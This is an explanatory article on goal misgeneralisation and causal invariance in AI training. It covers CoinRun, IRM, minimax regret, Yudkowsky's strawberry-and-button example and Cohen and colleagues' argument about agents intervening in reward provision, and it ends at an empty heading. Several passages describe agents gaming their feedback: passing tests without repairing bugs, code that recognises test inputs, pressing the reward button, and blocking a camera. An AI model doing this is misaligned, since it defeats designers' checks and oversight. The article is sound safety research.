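# When the stable, causal feature an AI learns in training is not the goal its designers meant

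## What it means for a feature to be causal and stable in training

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, some procedure scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The intended goal is the state of affairs the designers want the system to bring about, such as a repaired bug in a program. The algorithm uses only the reward, though, and many things other than the intended goal accompany high reward in training. The system may end up pursuing one of them.

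Goal misgeneralisation happens when an AI competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in simple video games. In one of them, CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training the coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

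One remedy from statistics is to train in many different settings and keep only the features whose relation to the reward is the same in all of them. If the coin's location varied between settings, reaching the end of the level would predict reward in only some of them, while touching the coin would predict it in all of them. Under the right conditions, the features that survive are causes of the reward, but they may not be what the designers wanted.

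### From the task to the reward

Take an AI agent whose job is to repair bugs in software. T is 1 if the agent has really repaired the bug (task done). M is 1 if the project's automated tests pass (check passed). R is the reward that the training system records. The tests respond to the state of the code, and the reward responds to the tests:

T → M → R

This picture is a causal graph. It has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Behind the arrows stand equations. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the standard form, in which every variable takes its value from a function of the variables that point to it, plus some noise of its own. Here that gives

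M ← f(T, noise)
R ← g(M, noise)

The noise in M includes tests that crash at random and bugs that the tests miss. The noise in R includes faults in the recording.

M is a direct cause, or parent, of R, because an arrow runs directly from M to R. T is an indirect cause, since it affects the reward only through the tests. M therefore screens off T, meaning that once we know whether the tests passed, learning whether the bug is really gone doesn't improve our prediction of the reward. In symbols, P(R | M, T) = P(R | M). An agent that fixes the bug but fails a faulty test can expect the same reward as an agent that fixes nothing and fails.

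Whether a cause counts as "direct" depends on which variables are on the list. If we remove M, the arrow runs from T to R, and the tests become part of the equation for R. The feedback process is everything between the state of the code and the recorded number, including the tests. A passed check is a reward-correlate, meaning something observable that goes with reward in training.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Giving the agent harder bugs changes the equation for T, and swapping a thorough set of tests for a thin one changes f. An environment is one training setting, and environments differ because part of the process that generates the data has changed. A feature is invariant if its relation to the target, here R, is the same in every environment considered.

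With harder bugs, repairs (T) become rarer, but a repair still leads to reward (R) as often as before, and so does a passed check (M). With thin tests, some unrepaired bugs pass the check and earn reward, which changes the relation between T and R. The relation between M and R stays the same because g has not changed, so M is more stable than T.

### Searching for the stable variables

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this kind of stability to find causes when the causal graph is unknown. Its procedure, invariant causal prediction, needs data from several environments. For every possible set of candidate variables, including the empty set, it tests whether the target's distribution given that set is the same in all environments. In the linear version, which fills most of the paper, a set passes if a single regression, with the same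 coefficients and error distribution, fits every environment. The procedure then keeps only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

The second step is needed because several sets usually pass. In a worked example by Peters and colleagues, the direct causes of the target are X2 and X3, and two sets pass the tests: {X2, X3} and {X2, X3, X4}. Their overlap is {X2, X3}. As long as nobody has intervened on the target itself, and no hidden variable interferes, the full set of direct causes is invariant. It is therefore one of the sets that pass, so the overlap can contain only direct causes. With finite data the tests make mistakes, so the guarantee is statistical. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, the output will include something that is not a direct cause at most 5% of the time.

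The guarantee is only against including variables that aren't causes. The procedure can still miss causes, and it often returns nothing. With a single environment, the empty set trivially passes, so the output is empty.

For the bug-repair agent, the output can be empty even when the data come from clearly different settings. Suppose the environments differ only in how hard the bugs are. Then {T}, {M} and {T, M} all pass, and the output is empty because {T} and {M} have no member in common. Adding an environment with thin tests makes {T}, the intended goal, fail. {M} and {T, M} still pass, so the output becomes {M}.

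That answer is correct as causal inference, and there is some evidence that the method finds real causes outside simulations. Peters and colleagues applied it to the activity of 6,170 genes in yeast. They treated samples of ordinary yeast as one environment and strains with a single deleted gene as the other, and held back some deletions to check the answers. At a strict significance level, the method produced eight cause-and-effect pairs that could be checked, and six were correct. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time. None of the other methods they ran got more than two of its top eight pairs right. Eight pairs is a small sample, and with a looser requirement on how well the model had to fit, 9 of 21 pairs were correct, which is still far above guessing.

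If a hidden variable affects both a cause and the target, the output may contain indirect causes in place of direct ones. Peters and colleagues prove that, under an assumption that rules out coincidental cancellations between causal paths, every variable in the output is still a direct or indirect cause of the target.

### Which interventions are valid

Testing every set of variables is hopeless when the input is an image or a large program. The number of sets doubles with each added variable, and it is doubtful that a single pixel causes much of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimization, which learns a representation of the input on which one and the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. Along with it they stated a result about what invariance selects: a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions if and only if it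 uses only the direct causes of the target. Such a predictor also has the lowest worst-case error across those environments. (They write that "one can show" this and do not give the proof.)

In their example, X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The random variation in X1 and in Y has variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Regressing Y on its cause X1 gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, while regressing Y on its effect X2 gives about 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. The difference is small, but a valid intervention may set X2 to a million while leaving Y unchanged, and any predictor that puts weight on X2 will then be badly wrong.

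Indirect causes are unstable for a similar reason. "All valid interventions" covers every change to the equation for M, including those that make the tests always pass or always fail. No predictor that relies on T remains stable under those changes.

Arjovsky and colleagues call an intervention valid if the graph stays free of loops, the expected value of the target given its direct causes stays the same, and the target's remaining variance stays within a finite range. The requirement on expected value matters most, because it excludes changes to how the target itself comes about. For the bug-repair agent, a new set of tests is a valid intervention, but a new rule for turning test results into reward is not. This exclusion is hard to avoid, because if the rule could change arbitrarily, nothing would have a stable relation to the reward. Invariant causal prediction would also return no variables,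 since no set of them would pass its test.

If the list of variables leaves out M, the passed check, then the tests are part of the equation for the reward R, and swapping them is not a valid intervention. With the tests fixed, the direct cause of reward is T, the repaired bug. So whether stability favours the repaired bug or the passed check depends on which variables are included and on what the designers vary.

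Some later work loosens the exclusion. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (2022) treats cases where the target's own equation also changes, but its method needs the target to have at least one direct effect that the interventions do not alter. That effect must not lie downstream of another effect that they do alter.

Most of this literature is about predicting a label. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study rewards instead, in one-step decisions. An agent sees some context, picks an action and receives a reward. They keep the exclusion as an assumption: an environment may affect the reward only by changing the context, and the function that yields the reward is the same everywhere. They also argue that invariance is only relevant here when part of the context is hidden. If nothing that affects the reward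 is hidden, the relation between what the agent sees and the reward it receives is already the same in every environment. But a hidden factor that affects both the reward and an observed feature can make that feature's relation to the reward shift from one environment to the next.

The direct-causes result assumes that training includes all valid interventions, which no real training run does. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) shows that when the environments vary only some of the variables, the largest invariant set consists of the direct causes, any direct effects of the target that the interventions did not reach, and the other parents of those effects. For example, if every recorded reward also adds a line to a dashboard, and no environment alters the dashboard, the new line predicts the reward as consistently across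 environments as the tests do, even though it does not cause the reward.

Invariant causal prediction would drop the dashboard line, because {M} passes without it, but a method that looks for the best stable predictor would keep it. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) introduced a closely related set called the "stable blanket", and *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) proves that a predictor built on the stable blanket does at least as well in every environment as one built on the direct causes alone. Stable and causal are therefore different properties, and they coincide only when the environments vary enough.

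### By-products, means and later links

The example has two more variables. The agent usually reproduces a bug before repairing it (K) and writes a note in the change log afterward (L).

K → T → M → R, with a side arrow T → L

The note L is a by-product. It predicts reward in training because repairs lead to notes, but no path of arrows leads from the note to the reward, so L is not a cause of reward. Adding a note without making a repair does not change the test results. A feature is usually called spurious if it predicts the target in training without causing it, so that the relation can break elsewhere. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids the term because the correlation is genuine when the target itself causes the feature, as with the dashboard.

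The end of the level in CoinRun is a by-product too. Touching the coin yields the reward, and the end of the level went along with it only because the coin was always there. (Running right did bring the agent to the coin in training, so one could also draw it as a means. The distinction is cleaner on paper than in a game.)

Reproducing the bug, K, is a means to the goal. It lies upstream of T and causes reward indirectly. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that learned to value a means for itself. In their maze game, Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest, and only opened chests earn reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys gained it nothing and collecting them delayed its reward.

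The passed check, M, comes between the goal and the reward, and it directly causes the reward. An agent that pursues M will make the tests pass in whatever way is easiest, whether that means fixing the bug or writing code that passes them without fixing it.

So, given enough valid interventions, a search for the direct causes of R discards the note and the reproduced bug, as the designers would hope. But it also discards the repaired bug, leaving only the passed check.

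Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation does not cover this outcome. They count a policy as misgeneralising if, in the new situation, it earns low reward but behaves more like a policy pursuing some reward function than like an unoptimised one. The "intended objective" in their definition is the training reward. An agent that tries to make tests pass, and succeeds, earns high reward, so it has not misgeneralised by that standard, although it has if the intended objective is repaired bugs.

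Arjovsky and colleagues touch on the same gap in the invented dialogue between two students that closes their paper. One student argues that most supervised learning (training on labelled examples) predicts human annotations, and that the picture is a cause of the label because people look at the picture to produce it. The other gives a case where the label comes from elsewhere, in which the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a tumour biopsy. If the designers want to know what a person would say about the picture, the causes of the annotation are the right thing to find. If they want to know whether the patient has a tumour but recorded only a radiologist's opinion, a stable cause of the label might be a shadow that radiologists tend to mistake for a tumour. The direct-causes result applies to both cases, because it concerns the causes of whatever the designers recorded as the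 target. It doesn't establish when those causes match the goal the designers meant.

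## The view that sufficiently varied training leaves only the intended goal

Supporters of varied training think that most known cases of goal misgeneralisation are like the one in CoinRun, where the wrong goal fits the training data through some accident of how people collected or built it, and would not fit different data. On this view, the reward already describes the intended goal well enough, and designers need training situations so varied that no other goal earns the reward in all of them.

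Arjovsky and colleagues make the case with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a network can get most labels right from the background alone, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other. The link between cows and grass varies between the countries while the shape of cows stays the same, which is evidence that the grass is incidental. Engineers usually destroy this evidence by pooling and shuffling all the data before training.

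### Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

To test the effect of variety, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin was placed randomly during training. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past it at test time, and doing so more often reduced this further. The agents were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, with no special method for finding stable features.

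The variety had to include the coin's position, though. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, each with its own layout, and learned to cope with new obstacles and enemies, but they learned nothing about the coin as long as it was always at the end.

They learned two different goals in its place, one in each part of the training algorithm. The actor picks the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether or not there was a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, but the actor went straight through it and kept moving right, in all 114 cases. Both "get to the wall" and "move right" had fitted the training levels perfectly.

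Results from a maze game were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to control a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. The trained agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had never separated colour from shape, so following either would have earned the same reward.

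In Keys and Chests, the agent's wrong goal, collecting keys, was a means to the reward. The agent gathered keys it didn't need, and sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to pick up the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it found keys more often than it opened chests, and finding keys still correlated with reward in training.

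Invariance can correct this mistake. Take a training maze with 5 keys and 10 chests. An agent that collects every key and uses it earns 5 rewards, one per key. In a maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, the same behaviour still earns only 5 rewards, so a key is worth half as much on average. The reward for each opened chest is the same in both mazes. Opening a chest also screens off holding a key, because once we know how many chests the agent has opened, knowing how many keys it picked up doesn't help us predict its reward. A search for stable features across both kinds of maze would drop the keys and keep the opened chests, as the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues mention that invariant prediction might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward, but they did not try it.

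### Invariant risk minimization, term by term

Moving the coin is easy for designers who already know that its position is the problem. Invariant risk minimization is for designers who don't know. They only have to sort the data by environment, and the training algorithm has to work out which features are unstable. In its practical form, the algorithm looks for the predictor Φ that minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the slope ∇_w taken at w = 1

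The sum runs over the training environments e. Φ is a neural network that turns an input into a score for the label, and Rᵉ(Φ) is its average error in environment e. If Rᵉ(Φ) were the only term in the sum, the formula would describe ordinary training.

The other term is a penalty that uses a dummy number, w, which multiplies the network's output. It stays at 1, so it never changes a prediction. The slope ∇_w Rᵉ measures how fast the error in environment e would change if w moved away from 1. If the slope is zero, scaling the network's scores up or down would not improve its predictions in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

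Arjovsky and colleagues tried this on Colored MNIST, a modified version of a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so that even a model that recognised every digit would match only 75% of them. They then coloured each image red or green to match its final label, except for 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicted the label better than shape did in both training environments, but matched it only 10% of the time in the test.

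A network that relies on colour has to use the same confidence in both environments. If it is 85% sure of the label that colour suggests, it is overconfident where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident where colour is right 90% of the time. Shrinking its scores would reduce the error in the first environment and stretching them would reduce it in the second, so both slopes are nonzero and the penalty is positive. A network that relies on shape can be 75% sure and have the right confidence in both environments.

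| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

The invariant method closed about nine-tenths of the gap between ordinary training and the greyscale network, which could not use colour. It did this with only two training environments, even though colour was a better guide than shape in both. A more familiar precaution, minimising the error in whichever training environment is worst, would not have worked. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to ordinary training with the environments weighted differently. Colour is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so it predicts better than shape under any weighting.

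Colored MNIST is an easy case in one respect, because it has a single unstable feature, which the experimenters deliberately varied between the two training environments.

### From labels to actions and rewards

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, applied the same principle to agents. Their method looks for a way to represent what the agent sees so that one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best in every training environment. In practice, each environment has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of them. The algorithm adjusts each environment's policy in turn so that the average gets more reward in that environment. Ideally, it reaches a set of policies that no such adjustment can improve.

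In one test, a simulated robot had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. Agents trained on 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green, and earned an average reward of 0.94 on those colours under both ordinary training and the invariant method. With grey keys, the average fell to 0.80 for the ordinary agents and 0.85 for the invariant agents. That gap is small compared with the variation among the ordinary agents, whose results had a standard deviation of 0.12 across ten training runs (against 0.03 for the invariant agents).

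In a door-opening task, the difference in success rates was similarly small, 81.0% against 78.2% at the highest hinge friction tested, but the difference in technique was clearer. In three of five runs, the robot trained the ordinary way used the outside of its hook, which works well only when the hinge moves easily. With the invariant method, the robot hooked the handle properly in all five runs.

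The largest gain came in a control problem where the agent received 1,000 distracting sensor readings, generated differently in each environment. After training in ten environments, agents were scored in a new one, with lower scores being better. The simpler version of the invariant method scored 43.2, compared with 68.8 for ordinary training. A controller that saw the true state of the system scored 32.1.

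None of these tests offered the agent a rival goal. A robot that struggles with grey keys has lost some competence, which is different from competently pursuing the wrong goal. The results are good evidence that invariance helps agents ignore distractions, but only indirect evidence about goals.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses expert demonstrations of a task to infer a reward function that would explain the experts' behaviour. If engineers pool the demonstrations, the inferred reward can reflect the experts' habits. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) treats each expert, or group of experts, as an environment and adds the slope penalty from invariant risk minimization. In a small grid world, three groups of simulated experts went from one corner to the opposite one by different routes, with far more demonstrations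 of some routes than of others. The standard method partly failed to recover a meaningful reward. With the penalty, the inferred reward accounted for the different routes and was much less tied to any one group.

They also tried the method on simulated walking robots. They inferred a reward from ten demonstrations per robot, altered the robot's body mass, trained a new agent from scratch on the inferred reward, and scored it on the true reward. For a two-legged walker, the agent trained on the reward from pooled demonstrations scored about −3 on average. Adding the invariance penalty raised the score to 4,163, above the original demonstrators' 3,565.

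However, much of that improvement may have little to do with invariance. A generic penalty that only keeps the reward function smooth, and uses no information about which expert did what, reached 3,388. On a one-legged hopper, it did slightly better than the invariance penalty (3,383 against 3,335). Also, the demonstrations in these tests differed only by random noise that the researchers added to the experts' actions, so the method had no real differences of habit to remove.

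### How many environments are enough?

The main technical objection is that invariant risk minimization often fails to find the invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of other, unstable features changes with the environment. If everything is linear, the method recovers the right predictor only when there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses unstable features meets the invariance requirement and has a lower training error than the right one, so the method selects it. In images, the unstable dimensions would normally far outnumber the environments.

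For non-linear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on nearly all the training data and so incurs almost no penalty. On inputs unlike the training data, it switches to the unstable features. If their relation to the label reverses in a new environment, it gets almost everything wrong there. The construction proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the training objective, but not that training would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) adds that the slope penalty is a weak substitute for the original requirement of one classifier that is best in every environment. Even on very simple problems modelled on the method's own motivating examples, the practical version can miss the natural invariance and generalise worse than ordinary training. It is also very sensitive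 to which examples are in the sample.

In defence of this view, Arjovsky and colleagues observed that two environments are often enough in practice, although they admitted from the start that they had no guarantee for the non-linear case. They think two environments suffice when only the causal features can have the same relation to the label in both. Later researchers have also repaired the penalty. On one variant of Colored MNIST, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a test loss of 0.29 for its revised objective, against 0.47 for the original penalty under the same optimisation procedure, 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for an oracle.

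Rosenfeld and colleagues still call invariant causal prediction a promising approach, but they criticize the objectives that people have derived from it. They also point out that if the training environments covered the full range of possible environments, ordinary training could be expected to do just as well. These objections do not refute the basic claim about variety, but they imply that the choice of environments matters more than the penalty. The CoinRun result suggests the same, since ordinary training was enough there once the coin's position varied.

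### Searching for the situations that separate two goals

If variety in training is mainly what rules out unintended goals, an algorithm could be used to find that variety. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this with an adversary that chooses training levels where the agent's regret is high. Regret is the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would earn in a level and the reward that the agent's policy earns there. The agent trains to reduce it. If the agent runs to the corner of a maze and ignores the cheese, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary chooses those mazes, and nobody has to know in advance that the corner is the problem.

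A training level is "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly in it and still do badly on the true goal. If a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing and rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average, even if it earns nothing in the distinguishing levels. Training that stops once the policy is within ε of the best achievable average reward can therefore stop at this policy if α is no larger than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this argument to prove that standard training permits goal misgeneralisation when distinguishing levels are rare. Their theorem does not establish whether training will produce such a policy.

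They also prove that minimax regret training does not permit it. Since the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret everywhere. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε even on the levels that the adversary likes best. Its average shortfall is then at most ε for any mixture of levels that it might meet after training, provided that the adversary could have chosen those levels too. (If the agent sees only part of the level, a weaker version of the bound holds.)

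The experiments used three grid worlds and varied α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. In one world the cheese usually lay in the corner, and in another it usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. Agents given standard training pursued the wrong goal until α reached about 10% in the corner and keys worlds and about 1% in the dish world. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

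In the corner world, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The best method used an adversary that could edit existing levels and was given the exact maximum reward for each. It was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When there were no distinguishing levels to start with, editing helped only if the edits could create some.

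Outside toy problems, designers can't realistically know the exact maximum reward for a level, so a practical alternative is to use the highest reward the agent has earned there. In Keys and Chests, this estimate made the level-editing adversary perform worse than standard training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely earned a high reward there by luck. The estimated maximum was therefore too low, which made regret appear small in the levels the agent most needed to train on.

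### What the recorded target has to stand for

Even if these problems can be solved and some future method always finds the direct causes of the recorded target, the designers get the intended goal only if the recorded target represents that goal.

This assumption is hard to notice in the games because they satisfy it so easily. The designers only wanted the agent to touch the coin or open a chest, and the reward depends directly on that act rather than on an indirect measure such as a set of software tests.

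Colored MNIST satisfies the assumption in a less obvious way. A quarter of its labels are wrong, but the errors are random, so the best guess for each label is still the digit's correct class. If the labellers had instead misread every 7 without a crossbar as a 1 in both environments, the best invariant predictor would classify those 7s as low digits.

The work on goals relies on the same assumption. Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that all the experts pursue the true goal of the task, whatever their individual preferences. A bad habit that every expert shared would be as stable as the goal, so their method could not remove it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume a reliable reward signal for the true goal in the distinguishing levels, and add that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

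Searching for high regret can make matters worse when the reward signal is unreliable. Suppose the bug-repair agent gets a reward of 1 when the tests pass. An agent that always gets the tests to pass, by whatever means, has zero regret in every environment, so the adversary has nothing to correct. An agent that repairs the bug but fails a faulty test has a regret of 1 if there was some other way to pass. The adversary will keep choosing such cases until the agent learns to pass the faulty test.

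## The view that stability favours the process that gives the feedback

An agent that learns to pass a faulty test has found a real cause of its reward. Several researchers expect this to happen generally, because a feedback process produces the reward. The reward's direct causes therefore lie inside that process, and they screen off the state of the world that the designers care about. On this view, a better search for stable causes of the reward doesn't help, because it will only find the feedback process more reliably.

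Take the bug-repair agent again, with its graph T → M → R. A repaired bug (T) can affect the reward (R) only through the test result (M), so the chance of reward after a repair is a sum over the two possible results:

P(R=1 | T=1) = P(M=1 | T=1) · P(R=1 | M=1) + P(M=0 | T=1) · P(R=1 | M=0)

For an unrepaired bug, the formula has T=0 wherever it had T=1. The formula combines how the tests respond to the code with how the reward responds to the tests, while the relation between M and R involves only the second. Anything that makes M unstable therefore makes T unstable too, unless two changes happen to cancel.

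### The repair and the tests in numbers

Suppose the agent repairs half of its bugs, and rewards are recorded slightly unreliably, so that a pass earns reward 90% of the time and a fail 10%. In environment A, the tests pass 95% of repaired bugs and 5% of unrepaired ones. Environment B has less thorough tests, which also pass 95% of repaired bugs but pass 40% of unrepaired ones.

A repaired bug earns reward 86% of the time in both environments. For an unrepaired bug, the chances are

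A: 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14
B: 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.42

Invariant causal prediction searches for features whose relation to the reward is the same in A and B. It rejects T because that relation differs, and keeps M because a pass earns reward 90% of the time in both and a fail 10%. It also rejects the empty set, because the overall rate of reward rises from 50% to 64%, so it returns {M}.

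Now suppose the designers use the thorough tests in both environments, which differ only in the share of bugs repaired, 50% in A and 80% in B. In both, a repaired bug earns reward 86% of the time and an unrepaired one 14% of the time. T and M both pass, so invariant causal prediction again returns nothing.

A method that looks for the most accurate stable predictor, such as invariant risk minimization, would still choose M. The test result (M) predicts the reward correctly 90% of the time, and the repair (T) does so 86% of the time. This difference comes entirely from the tests' mistakes. Without them, T and M would always agree, and no method could use the data to tell them apart.

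### From the strawberry to the button

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, described the problem with an example about fruit. In Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the designers want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. They teach it with examples. One person, User1, puts various objects on the pedestal. Another, User2, watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. A chain of causes leads to each label:

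strawberry → strawberry on pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges it to be a strawberry → button pressed

The designers mean the strawberry on the pedestal, but almost every example also fits "an object that makes User2 think of a strawberry" and "anything that gets the button pressed". Where these concepts give different labels, the ones causally closer to the button press fit the examples better. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. A model of what physically presses the button can account for that label, but a model of strawberries or of User2's judgement can't. If the examples include a few convincing fakes, a model of what User2 takes for a strawberry will fit them better than a model of actual strawberries.

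Concepts near the button also cover every real strawberry. A real strawberry gets the button pressed through User2, so it counts as "whatever gets the button pressed". That concept also covers a plastic strawberry, and a small robot that runs over and presses the button itself.

Yudkowsky's argument is about accuracy and applies even when all the data come from a single environment, but variety between environments strengthens it. If User2 is tired in one environment and alert in another, the relation between strawberries and the button will change, but the relation between her judgement and the button may stay the same.

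The AI also can't settle the question by experiment, because experimenting interferes with the channel that was supposed to carry information about what the designers meant. Suppose it isn't sure whether they meant strawberries or things that look like strawberries to User2. It puts a plastic strawberry on the pedestal and User2 presses the button, which supports "looks like a strawberry". The AI then presses the button itself with nothing on the pedestal, and the label is positive again, which supports "button pressed".

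One could restrict the AI to concepts about the object on the pedestal and rule out any that mention User2 or the button. Yudkowsky doubts that this would work for a very capable system. The permitted concept could include increasingly complicated properties of the object, until together they modelled what User2 will accept. He does not think the problem is hopeless, though. An algorithm might, for example, cap the complexity of the concept once the AI has learned it well enough.

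This problem might not show up in early tests. An AI that knows about fruit but not about human psychology can only learn the concept the designers want, because it can't represent the others. Later, when it understands User2 better, it can form a more accurate explanation of the old labels. The agents in CoinRun were presumably at the earlier stage, since a game-playing network of that size has no concept of the program that computes its score.

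*Environmental goals*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, presents this as a small formal problem in which the goal is an apricot on a plate. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. During training, the designers limit the agent's actions so that some of the other variables stay at zero. As long as they do, the reward R equals E₁. After training, the agent has a wider range of actions and can change those variables. Some of their values produce reward without any apricot, and more easily than apricots do. Comparing the training environments would not reveal this, because apricots and reward go together in all of them.

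The AI's own inputs add one more link to the causal chain. A companion piece, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016), points out that the AI has direct access only to the webcam's pixels, never to the strawberry. If it learns that the goal is a certain pattern of pixels, it can achieve that goal by holding a picture in front of the webcam.

### Predicting the annotators

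Arjovsky and colleagues describe labels in much the same way but draw a more optimistic conclusion. In their closing dialogue, the student says that "we predict human annotations" and adds that projects often use several annotators so that the label becomes almost a fixed function of the picture. If every environment shares this annotation process, the relation between picture and label is invariant.

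For the students, this explains why ordinary training does so well on labelled pictures. But any mistake that all the annotators make, like the misread 7s, is also invariant. Using several annotators averages out individual slips, such as the one with the banana peel, but it doesn't correct the label when a plastic strawberry fools everybody.

The same student suggests treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments, to exploit "the invariant part of behaviour leading to reward". For the bug-repair agent, that part is getting the tests to pass.

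### The number on the box and the number in the camera

It would be natural to blame all this on poor checks. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the problem would remain even with a perfect one. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the number is always right. A camera films the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward:

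state of the world → number on the box → number the camera sees → reward

Two hypotheses explain all the agent's past rewards equally well. One is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the other is that it equals the number the camera sees. An agent that maximises the number on the box will improve the world, since the box is accurate by assumption. An agent that maximises the number the camera sees could get a higher number by controlling the camera.

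A capable agent can find out which hypothesis is correct. Cohen and Hutter explain in an article in The Decoder that it could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward would then match the number on the paper. The agent would remember a reward that differed from the number on the box, so it would drop the box hypothesis and keep the camera hypothesis. No experiment could have the opposite result, because the box affects the reward only through the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

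This argument needs several assumptions, which Cohen discusses in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent has to be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It has to plan rationally under uncertainty, so that it sees the value of an experiment. It must not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis, and the experiment must be cheap. (Two more assumptions, that the agent could gain control over the world and that it would beat humans in a contest for it, lead from there to the catastrophe that the paper warns about.)

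Cohen gives examples where the assumptions fail. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates a simulated game, and it's hard to see how moving pawns could test the difference. A rational agent would not spend time trying. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may also find that experiments aren't worthwhile. But an agent that does economically useful work in the real world needs a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity to its model.

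The box is also relevant to the worked example, where the designers could keep T stable by using equally thorough tests in every environment. An agent that explores can undo this. Suppose it writes code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers. The tests then pass for some bugs that haven't been repaired, and a pass earns reward 90% of the time, as usual. The agent has made the tests unreliable, which the designers had avoided, so its experience now contains the evidence against T.

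In Hear This Idea, the host describes a game much like CoinRun, where a star is always on the right during training. Cohen replies that when the star turns up on the left, a good agent should try whichever goal seems more plausible and then update on the result. Cohen thinks agents that can't do this will be limited in what they can achieve. So mistakes like the one in CoinRun should become rarer as agents become more capable, at least while they can still observe their reward. But the same habit of testing hypotheses leads the agent to hold up the piece of paper.

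### Telling the agent which rewards don't count

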